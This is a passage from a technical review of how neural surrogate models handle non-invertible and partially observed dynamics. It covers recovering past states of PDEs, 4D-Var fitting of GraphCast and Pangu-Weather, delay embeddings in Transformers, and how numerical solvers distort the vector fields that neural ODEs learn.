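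DGenNO produced the worst reconstructions. It represents the initial field and the solution with one shared list of numbers, which it adjusts until the predicted final field fits the observation and the equation. Its inventors had not applied it to the Allen–Cahn equation, so Yang and colleagues trained it for this task and adapted its original search procedure. With DGenNO's own surrogate, the final fields predicted for the recovered initial fields had a relative error of 0.37 against the observations. When Yang and colleagues ran the same initial fields through a numerical solver, the error was 0.68. The initial fields themselves had an error of 1.57. A field of zeros would have an error of 1, and an unrelated field of the right overall size about 1.41.

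Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.37 and 0.68 to the forward surrogate. Another of their measurements supports this. When they gave the surrogate the true initial fields, it predicted the final fields with an average error of 0.49. The true initial fields therefore fitted the observations worse on average than the false ones did, so searching for a better fit could lead away from the true fields.

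The search method also contributed to the error. When Yang and colleagues ran a different search on the same trained networks, with eight starting points per field, the error in the initial fields fell from 1.57 to 0.66, while the solver's error for the final fields fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. Two sets of initial fields can therefore fit the observations about equally badly but differ greatly in how close they are to the true ones.

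The paper's own method, OCL-PDE, mainly belongs to the group that learns the past from the present. During training, an encoder compresses each initial field into 512 numbers, and a decoder learns to rebuild the initial field from these numbers and the final field. At test time the initial field is unknown, so a generative model samples the 512 numbers conditioned on the final field. The method averages 64 such reconstructions.

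| Method | Error in the initial field | Error in the final field, according to the solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OCL-PDE | 0.059 | 0.014 |
| OCL-PDE without the 512 numbers | 0.098 | 0.017 |
| PINO, a network trained to map final fields to initial ones | 0.185 | 0.031 |
| Conditional EDM, a diffusion model | 0.419 | 0.418 |
| DPS, a diffusion model steered by a learned forward model | 0.459 | 0.183 |
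| DGenNO, eight starting points | 0.664 | 0.626 |
| DGenNO, original search | 1.571 | 0.676 |

A close fit to the final state is weak evidence that the recovered initial field is accurate. Of the two diffusion models, DPS recovers initial fields that lead to final states with less than half the error of Conditional EDM's, but the initial fields themselves are no more accurate. Among the best methods, the 512 numbers reduce the error in the initial field by 40 percent but the error in the final field by only 17 percent.

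When Yang and colleagues swapped the final fields of two cases, the reconstructions changed in which phase filled which region. When they swapped the 512 numbers instead, the patterns inside the regions changed. This matches the calculation above, in which the final field constrains the layout of the phases strongly and the detail only weakly.

OCL-PDE worked under favourable conditions. The observed final fields came directly from the simulation, without measurement noise, so the network could use differences as small as 0.0004. Noise of 0.001 would hide the difference between starting values of 0.5 and 0.8. The test fields also came from the same random distribution as the training fields, so the generative model had accurately learned what initial fields look like. If the test fields came from a different distribution, the model might fill the regions with plausible detail that never existed.

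These errors don't show whether DGenNO's surrogate also folds its state space. An invertible but inaccurate surrogate could produce the same pattern, because the equation shrinks differences within a phase so strongly.

### A distribution of possible pasts

When several past states fit the data, it makes sense to return more than one. In *DiffUNet²*, Chu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model that takes the state at one time and generates possible states at an earlier or later time. Each run with new random noise gives another sample. The less well the data determine the past, the more the samples should differ.

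Chu and colleagues explain that diffusion, dissipation and mixing can make different earlier states evolve into similar later ones. In a smooth, fully observed system, these later states are never exactly equal. But in one of their data sets, simulations of materials deformed by a shock, the model receives only the density, so different complete states can look identical.

Chu and colleagues allow for this ambiguity in training by generating a past state, running it forward and penalizing only a mismatch with the later state. A common alternative is to run a state forward, run the result backward and penalize any difference from the original, but that would penalize the model for finding a different past that explains the later state equally well. Adding the mismatch penalty lowered backward errors by about 6 percent on three of four data sets for the version of the model that jumps directly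 to the requested time, but made little difference for the version that moves one step at a time.

This check uses the model's own forward prediction, so it doesn't penalize a false past that the model maps to the right later state. The model also learns from recorded pairs of states, which should make such errors less likely where data are plentiful.

On all four two-dimensional data sets, the better version of DiffUNet² had lower backward errors than the six models Chu and colleagues compared it with. Going backward was harder than going forward on three of the data sets, but not on a simulation of a shock wave hitting the boundary between two fluids. This is probably because small disturbances of the boundary grow after the shock, so errors in them shrink when the model works backward.

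The distributions were too narrow, however. Chu and colleagues divided the spread of 32 samples by the error of their average, which should give a ratio close to 1. For backward predictions, the ratio was between 0.26 and 0.61. The lowest value came from a reaction–diffusion system, where the error was almost four times what the spread suggested. Someone who treated the samples as the full range of possible pasts would often exclude the true one. Chu and colleagues list better calibration as future work.

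A narrow distribution does less harm in design, where any past that leads to the desired outcome will do. Scientists who study the shock-driven materials used DiffUNet² to design starting shapes. They drew the final shape they wanted, generated starting shapes that might produce it, and could then choose which ones to examine with a computationally demanding simulation. The simulation can expose a false preimage because it shows whether a starting shape leads to the desired result. This check is not enough to reconstruct a historical event, since several pasts may pass it and only one of them happened.

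### Adjusting the initial conditions of a weather model

Weather services have long searched for initial states that fit later observations. One method, 4D-Var, adjusts the state at the start of a time window until the model's trajectory fits the observations throughout the window. It is a form of data assimilation, which combines a numerical model with noisy, scattered measurements. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) describes how to apply 4D-Var to neural weather models.

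The necessary gradient comes from a calculation that runs backward in time, which *A Tutorial on Bayesian Data Assimilation* (2021) sets out. Let dₖ be the weighted misfit to the observations at time k, expressed as a change in the model state, and let Mₖ₊₁ be the Jacobian of the model step from time k to time k + 1. The calculation starts at the last observation and repeats

gₖ = dₖ + Mₖ₊₁ᵀ gₖ₊₁

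until it reaches the initial time, where it gives the gradient. For a conventional weather model, writing the code for these transposed Jacobians takes a great deal of expert work. For a neural network, standard software produces them automatically.

The calculation runs backward without inverting the model. It multiplies by the transpose of each Jacobian, which exists even if the determinant is zero. The method therefore works on a map with folds just as it does on an invertible one, so a successful search is no evidence that the model is invertible.

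In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) applied such a search to GraphCast, a neural weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast takes two global states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a conventional forecast model. Vonich and Hakim started each search from the ERA5 state and adjusted it to reduce GraphCast's forecast error, measured against ERA5 at every six-hour step. They began with a two-day window and extended it by three days at a time, because fitting a long trajectory all at once is much harder.

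They did this for 732 starting times in 2020 with a window of 14 days. After ten days, the average error was 86 percent lower than in forecasts from the original ERA5 states, and the smallest improvement was 77 percent. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the window to 32 days. They first reported in 2025 that these forecasts had statistically significant skill until day 33, about twice the usual estimate of how far ahead forecasts can be useful.

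The adjustments were small, typically changing the temperature at a pressure level about 1.5 kilometres above sea level by a third of a degree, which is similar to the usual error in such reconstructions. Small changes can have large effects because GraphCast is chaotic, with differences between nearby states doubling about once a day after an initial decline. A difference that doubles every day grows by a factor of about four billion in 32 days. Single-precision numbers, which carry about seven digits, are too coarse to track such growth, and Vonich and Hakim used double precision for the long windows.

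No forecaster could have issued these forecasts, because the search uses the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict. Day 33 is also only one day past the end of the 32-day window, so nearly all of that skill is a fit to known data. The 14-day searches are a better test, because their advantage over the ordinary forecasts lasted until about day 30. However, this advantage only requires the fitted trajectory to be close to the real atmosphere on day 14, so the initial state could still be wrong.

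### Corrections that fit one model's errors

A small example shows how a false initial state can produce a perfect forecast. Suppose the true system halves its state in each step, while a model computes 0.5x + 0.1, so its output is always 0.1 too high. The true initial state is 1 and its successor is 0.5, but the initial state is estimated as 1.3. A search for the initial state from which the model produces 0.5 gives 0.8, because 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5. The misfit is now zero and the estimate is closer to the truth than before, but it is too low. The search lowered it by 0.5, of which 0.3 removed the error in the estimate and 0.2 compensated for the error in the model.

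A second model that computes exactly 0.5x would show the overcorrection. Its forecast from 1.3 is 0.65, an error of 0.15, and its forecast from 0.8 is 0.4, an error of 0.1. Its error therefore falls by a third, while the first model's fell by 100 percent. Both models are invertible, so folds do not cause the difference.

Vonich and Hakim also ran Pangu-Weather, a neural weather model from Huawei with a different design, from the initial states they had optimized for GraphCast. At day four, the optimization had lowered GraphCast's error by 62 percent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 percent, though some Pangu-Weather forecasts became worse. In a 2024 study of a single heatwave, they had found similar improvements in both models and concluded that model error was not critical. After studying the larger sample, they came to think that the adjustments partly correct errors in ERA5 and partly compensate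 for errors specific to GraphCast.

The difference between 62 and 21 percent doesn't measure these two parts exactly. Pangu-Weather starts from one state instead of two, so it received only half of each optimized input. It also has no input for vertical wind, and its finer grid meant the adjusted states had to be interpolated. These differences would reduce the benefit even if every adjustment were correct.

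Some physical evidence also suggests that part of the adjustment corrects real errors in ERA5. On average, the changes strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other studies have found that ERA5 underestimates parts of this circulation. But applying the average change to every initial state improved forecasts by only 1 to 2 percent, so most of the benefit came from changes specific to each date.

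### Separating errors in the state from errors in the model

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), Vonich and Hakim tested whether adjusting GraphCast's weights would work as well as adjusting its initial states. They used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small, restricted correction to a network's weights, and fitted a new correction for each of 36 starting dates in 2017. GraphCast's error over ten days fell by 79 percent when they adjusted only the initial state, 76 percent when they adjusted only the weights, and 80 percent when they adjusted both.

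They then varied how strongly the search penalized changes to the weights and to the initial state. Moving from almost only weight changes to almost only state changes hardly affected the fit, so the data could not determine how much of the error came from the initial state. This ambiguity remains even if every version of the model is invertible, because each version assigns a different past to the same observations.

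To reduce the ambiguity, Vonich and Hakim tested changes to the initial state on a second model, Pangu-Weather. The search kept a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. If a change helped only GraphCast, the search discarded it and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. The following figures are average reductions over ten days in the error of a standard forecast variable, the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface.

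| Adjustment | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial state, without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| Initial state, with the referee | 31% | 21% |
| Initial state and weights, with the referee | 75% | does not apply |

Requiring the initial state to benefit Pangu-Weather as well as GraphCast reduced the gap between the two models from 64 percentage points to 10. It also removed more than half of GraphCast's original improvement, which shows how much of that improvement came from the initial state compensating for GraphCast's own errors. Most of the lost improvement returns once the weight changes are included.

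The weight changes are an imperfect estimate of GraphCast's errors, though. Used with the unmodified ERA5 states, they improved forecasts by 7 percent on the first day but worsened them by 9 percent on the fifth. They work only with the initial state found in the same search, which may be a sign of overfitting. Vonich and Hakim write that this makes them less certain of their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

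Agreement between the models also does not prove that the new initial states are more accurate. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather may share errors, and both were compared with ERA5, which has errors too. The 21 percent figure for Pangu-Weather is also weaker evidence than the earlier comparison, because the search now selected changes that lowered this same error. Observations left out of ERA5, or a third weather model, would provide a more independent test.

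### What a test for folds would need

Both weather studies show that a recovered past state can give a better fit without being closer to the true one. Neither study tests GraphCast for folds, and their finding is a related but weaker claim, because the invertible model 0.5x + 0.1 has the same problem.

In the November study, Vonich and Hakim note that GraphCast can damp small-scale changes to the initial state so quickly that these changes hardly affect the misfit. They added a penalty to keep such noise out of their solutions. The damping could be a strong but invertible contraction, as with the diffusing wave, or GraphCast could map some different states to exactly the same successor. The misfit alone can't distinguish these cases.

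GraphCast's two-state input also complicates the definition of a fold. A step maps the pair of states (a, b) to (b, N(a, b)), so two different pairs can have the same successor only if they share b and differ in a. If b contained everything that affects the future weather, a perfect model could ignore a. It would then be non-invertible on the set of all pairs without making any forecast errors. This would be harmless for pairs that the real atmosphere can produce, because b would also determine a. It would matter in a search that can change a and b separately, because the search could choose an a that the real atmosphere could not have had six hours before b.

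The search in the weather studies adjusts about 10.8 million numbers, too many for exact verification. A simpler test would be to repeat the search from several starting states and compare the results. If two solutions fit equally well but differ substantially, one can run the model from points on the straight line between them. If all of these points fit too, the model is probably damping the difference between the solutions. If the misfit rises and then falls again, as it does between 2/3 and 1 in the logistic example, the two solutions are separate preimages or nearly so.

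## Missing variables: Transformers trained on partial observations

GraphCast takes two successive states of the atmosphere as input. Many surrogates have a more basic need for earlier measurements because their data leave out part of the state. A camera may record a pendulum's angle but not its velocity, and a probe behind an obstacle in a stream measures the water's speed at only one point. The full system is still invertible, but the recorded variables can change in ways that no invertible map of those variables can reproduce.

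The frictionless oscillator's next position depends on its velocity, so position alone does not determine the future, nor does it determine the past. With a time step of a quarter period, the next position equals the current velocity, so oscillators at positions 0 and 0.5 that both have velocity 1 both move to position 1. Their full states remain different, because (0, 1) goes to (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) goes to (1, −0.5).

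In continuous time, missing variables make the recorded trajectories cross. *Augmenting Neural Differential Equations to Model Unknown Dynamical Systems* (2020) uses the example of wolves, rabbits and bears. If nobody counts the bears, the same numbers of wolves and rabbits can lead to different changes, so trajectories cross when wolves are plotted against rabbits.

### How many measurements are enough

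Earlier measurements can supply the missing information. In 1981, Floris Takens proved that enough successive measurements generally identify the full state. Śpiewak (2025) states the conditions in *On the regularity of time-delayed embeddings with self-intersections*. The states must form a smooth, compact space of dimension d, and the map from each state to the next must be smooth with a smooth inverse. For typical maps and typical smooth measurements, k successive measurements then determine the state uniquely if k is at least 2d + 1.

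This number comes from comparing equations with degrees of freedom. A pair of states has 2d degrees of freedom, and the two states produce the same list of k measurements only if k equations hold. When k exceeds 2d, there are more equations than degrees of freedom, so different states typically have different lists. On a limit cycle, where d is 1, two successive measurements turn the cycle into a closed curve in the plane, which may cross itself like a figure eight. A third measurement separates the strands where they cross. Śpiewak shows that if such crossings are acceptable, any k greater than d is typically enough to identify almost every state.

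Real measurements are not always typical. If an engineer measures the oscillator's position every half period, the readings alternate between x and −x. These readings do not depend on the velocity, so taking more of them cannot reveal it. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli, who extended the theorem to fractal attractors, exclude such cases by requiring that, for every p below k, the states that return to themselves after p steps form a set of dimension less than p/2. The oscillator violates this condition at p = 2, because every state on its cycle returns after two steps and the cycle has dimension 1.

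Symmetry can also make the full state impossible to recover, however many measurements are taken. The equations of Lorenz's 1963 system stay the same when x and y both change sign, so the states (x, y, z) and (−x, −y, z) produce the same values of z at all later times. *Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction* (2018) points out that the signs of x and y therefore cannot be determined from z.

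### One past or two in the Brusselator

The Brusselator shows how much the choice of variable matters. One Euler step involves five numbers: the two concentrations before the step, the two after it, and the step length τ. Cui and colleagues fix three of these numbers and solve for the other two, in all ten possible combinations. The solution is unique in five cases, and there can be several solutions in the other five.

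Suppose that a = 1, b = 2.1 and τ = 0.15, and that a chemist measures x as 0.8 and then as 0.7796. The Euler equation for x contains y only once, so it is easy to solve:

y = (0.7796 − 0.8 + τ(b + 1) · 0.8 − τa) / (τ · 0.8²) = 2.1.

The equation for y then gives the next value, 2.1504, and the history is complete.

Now suppose that the chemist measures only y, and finds 2.1 and then 2.1504. The unknown x satisfies a quadratic equation,

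τ · 2.1x² − τbx + 0.0504 = 0,

which has the solutions 0.8 and 0.2. Both are positive, so neither is physically impossible. A third measurement settles the matter, because the next y is 2.200 if x was 0.8 and 2.212 if x was 0.2.

The time step can be ambiguous too. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, with b = 2, the measurements are compatible with a step of either 0.27 or 0.13. The shorter step would require a negative concentration of y in the past, so a chemist could rule it out.

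Even when measurements of x determine y uniquely, small errors in them can make the calculated y inaccurate. The formula for y divides by τx², so an error of 0.001 in the second measurement of x changes y by 0.01 when x is 0.8, and by 0.17 when x is 0.2. The Lorenz system has a similar problem when only x is measured. The value of y follows from x and its rate of change. But z equals 28 − (y′ + y)/x, which cannot be calculated at x = 0, and the trajectory passes through x = 0 every time it changes lobes.

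Shaa and Guet (2026) fitted equations to the record of x and its derivatives in *Differential-Embedding Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems from Scalar Time Series*. Without noise, their Lorenz forecasts from the best of eight starting points in each run stayed accurate for 18 Lyapunov times (the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7). With 15 to 30 percent noise, even the best forecasts were short. Longer lists of measurements help to average out noise, but Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) explain in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* that while too few measurements amplify noise, too many distort the attractor and make it harder to model.

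### What a Transformer does with five measurements

A Transformer, the network design behind most large language models, takes a sequence of inputs, so it can use a list of past measurements directly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest version, which has a single layer. Its attention mechanism forms a weighted average of the encoded measurements, with positive weights that add up to 1. The network adds this average to the encoding of the latest measurement to get a short list of numbers h, called the latent coordinates. An ordinary network then predicts the next measurement from h alone. Even if the measurements identify the state, the network loses that information if it maps two different histories to the same h.

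One of the group's tests used two masses connected by springs, a linear system with two positions and two velocities. When the network received only the first mass's position, it needed four successive readings to reproduce the system's two natural frequencies; three were too few. Takens's theorem guarantees that nine are enough in general, but this system needs fewer because it is linear, so each reading is a fixed combination of the previous four.

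The Van der Pol oscillator experiments compared networks that received different inputs and predicted the position 0.1 time units later. Some of the Transformers had positional encoding, which marks the order of the readings.

| Input | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Current position and velocity | 0.00000015 |
| Current position | 0.025 |
| Last five positions, without positional encoding | 0.0018 |
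| Last five positions, with positional encoding | 0.00002 |

The missing velocity explains most of the error in the second row. At a given position, the oscillator may be moving either way, so a network without history predicts roughly the average of the possible next positions and misses by about 0.1 times the velocity. The squared velocity averages about 2 on this cycle, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.02. More training would not reduce this error. Giving the network five positions lowers it by a factor of 1,200, but it is still 140 times higher than with a measured velocity.

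### Two latent dimensions or three

The Chafee–Infante equation,

∂u/∂t = u − u³ + ν ∂²u/∂x²,

has the same form as the Allen–Cahn equation in one dimension. Duthé and colleagues set ν = 0.16 and kept u at zero at both ends of an interval of length π. The long-term states then lie on a two-dimensional surface, on which the amplitudes φ₁ and φ₂ of the two longest sine waves determine everything else. The networks received five successive readings of u from a single point near one end, which matches Takens's number for d = 2.

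When Duthé and colleagues plotted just two successive readings, states with opposite signs of φ₁ almost coincided. A linear calculation explains this near u = 0, where the reading is about 0.11φ₁ + 0.22φ₂ and the two waves grow by factors of 1.45 and 1.17 between readings. The states (0.1, −0.05) and (−0.1, 0.05) are 0.22 apart, but their last two readings are only 0.0035 apart. Using five readings increases that distance only to 0.011.

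These two states are mirror images, since the equation stays the same when u changes sign. Duthé and colleagues suggest that this symmetry might make the surface harder to unfold. Unlike the symmetry of the Lorenz system, this one does not hide the state completely, because changing the sign of u also changes the sign of every reading, so mirror images have opposite records.

In all the networks with two latent coordinates, h failed to unfold the surface, even though the surface is two-dimensional. In a typical one, the surface collapsed onto a thick curve. These networks' errors varied widely between training runs, and some were worse than those of a network without history. With three latent coordinates, all but one of the networks unfolded the surface, and the typical error was lowest. Duthé and colleagues conclude that two coordinates force the network to compress the history before it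 has separated the states.

The networks without positional encoding cast some doubt on this explanation. In those networks, apart from constants,

h = xw + sw′,

where x is the latest reading, s is the weighted average of all five, and w and w′ are fixed vectors. Such an h lies in a plane even if it has three coordinates, so the third coordinate adds no room for unfolding. Yet Duthé and colleagues found no systematic difference between networks with and without positional encoding. At least part of the benefit may therefore come from easier training.

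### Leaving out the Reynolds number

A missing constant can cause the same kind of overlap as a missing variable. When a fluid flows past a cylinder, vortices break away behind it at regular intervals. The pattern depends on the Reynolds number, which measures the fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity. Duthé and colleagues trained Transformers on the velocity at one point in simulated flows with Reynolds numbers from 125 to 725. One network also received the Reynolds number.

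Both networks predicted the next velocity reasonably well, with an average error of at most about 0.023 for any test flow. The network without the Reynolds number did worse near the ends of the range and outside it. The latent coordinates differed much more. The network with the Reynolds number gave each flow its own closed curve, and these curves lined up in order, whereas curves from different flows overlapped in the other network.

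To see whether this mattered, Duthé and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole velocity field from h with a separate regression method. The table gives the average absolute error.

| Network | Whole field | Wake behind the cylinder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the Reynolds number | 0.00745 | 0.0133 |
| With the Reynolds number | 0.000112 | 0.000248 |

Leaving out the Reynolds number made the error about 70 times larger over the whole field and about 50 times larger in the wake. Without it, the regression had an error above 0.005 even on the training samples, which suggests different fields had almost the same h. Duthé and colleagues split the samples at random, so training and test samples came from the same flows. The test therefore measures how well h identifies a field, but not how well the method would reconstruct a flow with a new Reynolds number.

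In principle, the history of the velocity should contain enough information to determine the Reynolds number. But training penalized only errors in the next measurement, and flows with similar Reynolds numbers have similar next measurements, so the network could merge them with little increase in error. In Ostrow and colleagues' experiments on the Lorenz system, networks whose internal values contained more information about the unrecorded variables also tended to predict better, with a correlation of 0.76. The cylinder networks show that this connection can be weak.

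### When invertibility is the wrong requirement

Suppose an engineer records only the oscillator's position and, knowing that the physics is reversible, fits a continuous invertible map from each position to the next. Such a map is either strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. If it is increasing, the forecast positions never reverse direction. If it is decreasing, the same is true of the sequence formed by every second position. Neither kind of map can sustain an oscillation with a period longer than two steps, however good the data are. The true map is invertible in position and velocity together, but requiring invertibility in position alone imposes a false constraint.

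A non-invertible model is sometimes the better description. In his 1963 study, Lorenz plotted each maximum of z against the next, and the points fell almost exactly on a curve that rises to a sharp peak and then falls. Each maximum nearly determines the next, but it typically has two possible predecessors. An invertible network fitted to these maxima would have to get one side of the peak wrong.

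A model that has to recover past states needs more information, and earlier measurements are often the easiest source. *History-informed Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) uses a series of positions to infer the information about the missing velocity that a mechanical model needs. *Augmenting Neural Differential Equations* trains a second network to estimate the unrecorded variable's starting value. If the missing quantity is a known constant, such as the Reynolds number, supplying it directly is simpler.

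*Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) adds zeros to each data point so that trajectories can avoid each other in the larger space. This lets the model represent more maps, but the zeros carry no information, so two full states with the same measurement still start from the same point and get the same forecast. To separate them, the model must fill the extra dimensions with information that differs between the two states, such as a summary of each one's history.

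If no further information is available, the model can predict a distribution, as the generative models for past states do. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) infers a latent state from several video frames and predicts the next one as a Gaussian. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it can represent uncertainty around one value but is a poor fit for the Brusselator example, where the unknown value is either 0.2 or 0.8. If both are equally likely, the Gaussian's mean is 0.5, and an Euler step from there takes y to 2.179 instead of the measured 2.150.

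### Invertible models in a larger state space

Despite these examples, an invertible model with enough dimensions can be faithful to a system that looks non-invertible in the recorded variables. When a list of measurements identifies the full state, the map from one list to the next is the true flow map in different coordinates, so it is invertible on all the lists that the system can produce.

*Identify then Realize* (Li, Moyer and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a learned model achieves this. An encoder turns a series of measurements, such as pendulum angles, into a latent state, and a neural ODE (a network that represents the rate of change) carries that state forward. If different states have different histories, and the encoder keeps enough information to predict its own next value and reproduce the current measurement, the latent state matches the physical one up to a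 smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The latent state must have at least as many dimensions as the physical state. The theorem assumes noiseless measurements, and training does not guarantee that its conditions hold. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues supplied the correct number of dimensions.

Recovering the state does not prove that the model has the right equations. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) makes this point about a classic model of nerve impulses, using only records of current and voltage. It argues that the learned dynamics must also match the physical equations when an experimenter intervenes in new ways.

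In *Learning partially observed systems with neural Hamiltonian ordinary differential equations*, Meltzer, Eidnes and Stasik (2026) show that a model can make large errors even when it is invertible and has the right number of dimensions. They simulated three masses joined by nonlinear springs and trained models on the motion of only two, along with the third mass's starting state. Over a period 20 times as long as the training period, a plain neural ODE had a median squared error of 474 for the hidden mass. A model that conserved energy reduced this to 0.3, and one that also included the known masses and the formula for kinetic energy reduced it to 0.0004. The exact flow of a plain neural ODE is also invertible, so the improvement came from the added physics.

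## Neural ODEs: a damped pendulum learned as a growing one

A neural ODE uses a network to represent the rate of change of the state and a numerical solver to compute the prediction from it. The name dates from 2018, although the copper model of 1992 already worked this way. Networks built from tanh or rectified linear units are Lipschitz continuous whatever their weights, so the exact flow of the learned rate of change g is invertible.

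A numerical solver only approximates that flow, though, and its finite steps can still send different states to the same point. Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019) give an example in *ANODE* with a single rectified linear unit. For the vector field g(z) = −3 max(0, z), an Euler step of length 1 sends both 1 and −2 to −2, while the exact flow takes 1 to 0.05 and leaves −2 where it is. The field's Lipschitz constant is 3, so Euler steps shorter than 1/3 are always invertible, but this step is three times that long.

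A shorter step removes such a fold. A second problem, which is harder to notice, arises in training. The optimizer changes the weights until the solver's output matches the data, so the learned field has to compensate for the solver's errors and can be wrong even when the forecasts are right.

In *Numerical Artifacts in Learning Dynamical Systems*, Lu and Tsai (2025) trained a network on measurements of a pendulum that friction slowly brings to rest. They used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver in training, and the fitted points matched the data well. When they integrated the same learned vector field with much finer steps, the pendulum's swings grew instead of dying away.

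### What a perfect fit makes the network learn

Small deviations from an equilibrium split into modes that obey z′ = λz. The real part of the complex number λ is the mode's rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part is the rate at which it turns. An exact step of length h multiplies z by exp(λh). A solver multiplies it by p(λh) instead, where p is the solver's stability function:

- explicit Euler, which uses the rate of change at the start of the step: p(ξ) = 1 + ξ
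- implicit Euler, which uses the rate at the end: p(ξ) = 1/(1 − ξ)
- implicit midpoint, which uses the rate halfway between the old and new states: p(ξ) = (1 + ξ/2)/(1 − ξ/2)
- fourth-order Runge–Kutta: p(ξ) = 1 + ξ + ξ²/2 + ξ³/6 + ξ⁴/24

Suppose that the data come from the true rate λ and that the network learns the rate λ̂. If the solver takes one step per measurement and reproduces the data exactly, then

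p(λ̂h) = exp(λh).

Unless p is the exponential function itself, λ̂ generally differs from λ.

An undamped oscillator that turns by 0.5 radian per step has λh = 0.5i and exp(λh) = 0.878 + 0.479i. Explicit Euler reproduces this step when 1 + λ̂h = 0.878 + 0.479i, so the learned value is λ̂h = −0.122 + 0.479i. The negative real part is damping that the true oscillator does not have. An Euler step is a straight line, and a step along the tangent would end outside the circle, so the learned vector has to point slightly inward for the step to end on the circle. Implicit Euler uses the vector at the end of the step, which has to point outward.

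| Solver used in training | Learned λ̂h | Amplitude after one turn of the learned field, starting from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit Euler | −0.122 + 0.479i | 0.20 |
| Second-order Runge–Kutta | −0.006 + 0.482i | 0.92 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 0.0001 + 0.5002i | 1.001 |
| Implicit Euler | 0.122 + 0.479i | 4.97 |
| Implicit midpoint | 0.511i | 1 |

Implicit midpoint neither damps nor amplifies the oscillation, but the field learned with it rotates 2 percent too fast, so its solution is half a turn ahead after about 23 turns.

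In every row of the table, the fitted step is the true rotation by 0.5 radian, with determinant 1. A perfectly fitted step is also invertible for damped modes, whichever solver the engineer used, because an exponential is never zero. A search for folds or second preimages in the fitted step would find none, even though two of the fields predict strong decay or growth that does not exist. A solver applied to a fixed field, however, can produce a step that is not invertible. The Runge–Kutta polynomial above is zero at ξ = −1.73 ± 0.89i, so for a spiral with those values, one step sends every state to the equilibrium.

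### Why the pendulum's swings grew

A solver's stability region is the set of values ξ for which |p(ξ)| is at most 1, so that its steps do not enlarge z. Lu and Tsai show that fitting data from a decaying or undamped mode puts λ̂h inside this region or on its edge. For explicit Euler, the region is a disc to the left of the imaginary axis, so the learned mode always decays. For fourth-order Runge–Kutta, the region extends slightly to the right of the axis. There, the solver's steps shrink z even though the learned field makes it grow, as happened with the pendulum.

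For small steps, this solver gives an undamped mode with angular frequency ω a false growth rate of about ω⁶h⁵/144. Because this rate scales with the fifth power of the step h, the error is negligible for short steps and serious for long ones. Lu and Tsai do not state the step for the run with the growing swings, but they do for another pendulum experiment, which has friction coefficient 0.02, g/L = 9.81 and h = 0.1. Small swings of that pendulum have a period of 2.0 and decay at a rate of 0.01. With a step of 0.1, swings in the Runge–Kutta field would decay at 0.0099. They begin to grow when the step exceeds about 0.28, which means fewer than about seven measurements per period. At a step of 0.4, or five measurements per period, the learned growth rate is 0.05. The learned swings then double every 14 time units, while those of the real pendulum take 69 to halve.

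This is dangerous because five measurements per period look sufficient. The Nyquist criterion, the usual rule for sampling an oscillation, only requires more than two.

In the experiment with h = 0.1, Lu and Tsai compared other solvers. Explicit Euler led to much stronger damping and implicit Euler to much larger oscillations, while implicit midpoint was the most accurate. These results agree with the linear formula, which gives rates of −0.50 for explicit Euler, +0.48 for implicit Euler and −0.0102 for implicit midpoint. Training with implicit Euler produces a growing model here for any step above about 0.002. Engineers normally value this solver for its stability, since it damps errors that would make explicit Euler blow up, but in training the same damping hides growth in the learned field.

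In their original abstract, Lu and Tsai warn that a learned system may rotate the wrong way, but in their analysis it rotates correctly for the solvers in the table, as long as the data satisfy the Nyquist criterion. For the Runge–Kutta methods, this result applies to the solution with the smallest λ̂h, but other solutions exist. With second-order Runge–Kutta, λ̂h = −1.994 − 0.482i fits the oscillator just as exactly as the value in the table, yet its trajectories rotate backwards and lose 86 percent of their amplitude per step. The solver and data alone cannot exclude this solution, so the outcome depends on where training starts and which solutions it favours.

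### The altered equation that fits the data

Most systems are nonlinear, and then no single number λ̂ describes the learned field. For small steps, a power series takes its place. *Inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (2020) introduced the idea, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, developed it further. Let f be the true rate of change. The inverse modified differential equation has the rate

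fₕ = f + h f₁ + h² f₂ + …,

with the corrections chosen so that one solver step on fₕ equals one exact step on f. To find them, one expands both steps in powers of h and matches the terms. For explicit Euler, the first correction is f₁ = ½f′f, where f′ is the Jacobian of f. For an oscillator with f(x) = Ax, this is ½A²x = −½ω²x, an arrow that points straight at the equilibrium. The series thus predicts false damping at the rate hω²/2, or 0.125 per step when the oscillator turns by 0.5 radian, close to the exact 0.122.

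For the logistic equation, the learned field can be calculated exactly. If a network trains on accurate data and its solver takes one Euler step of length h per measurement, the learned field must be (F(x) − x)/h, where F is the true flow map. With h = 1.5, solutions of this field return to the equilibrium x = 1 at a rate of 0.52 instead of 1, and small populations grow at a rate of 2.32 instead of 1. An Euler step with the true field folds at this step length, as the first section showed, but a step with the learned field does not, because it reproduces F. From a population of 0.9, the step with the learned field gives the correct value of 0.976, while integrating that field accurately over the same time gives 0.953.

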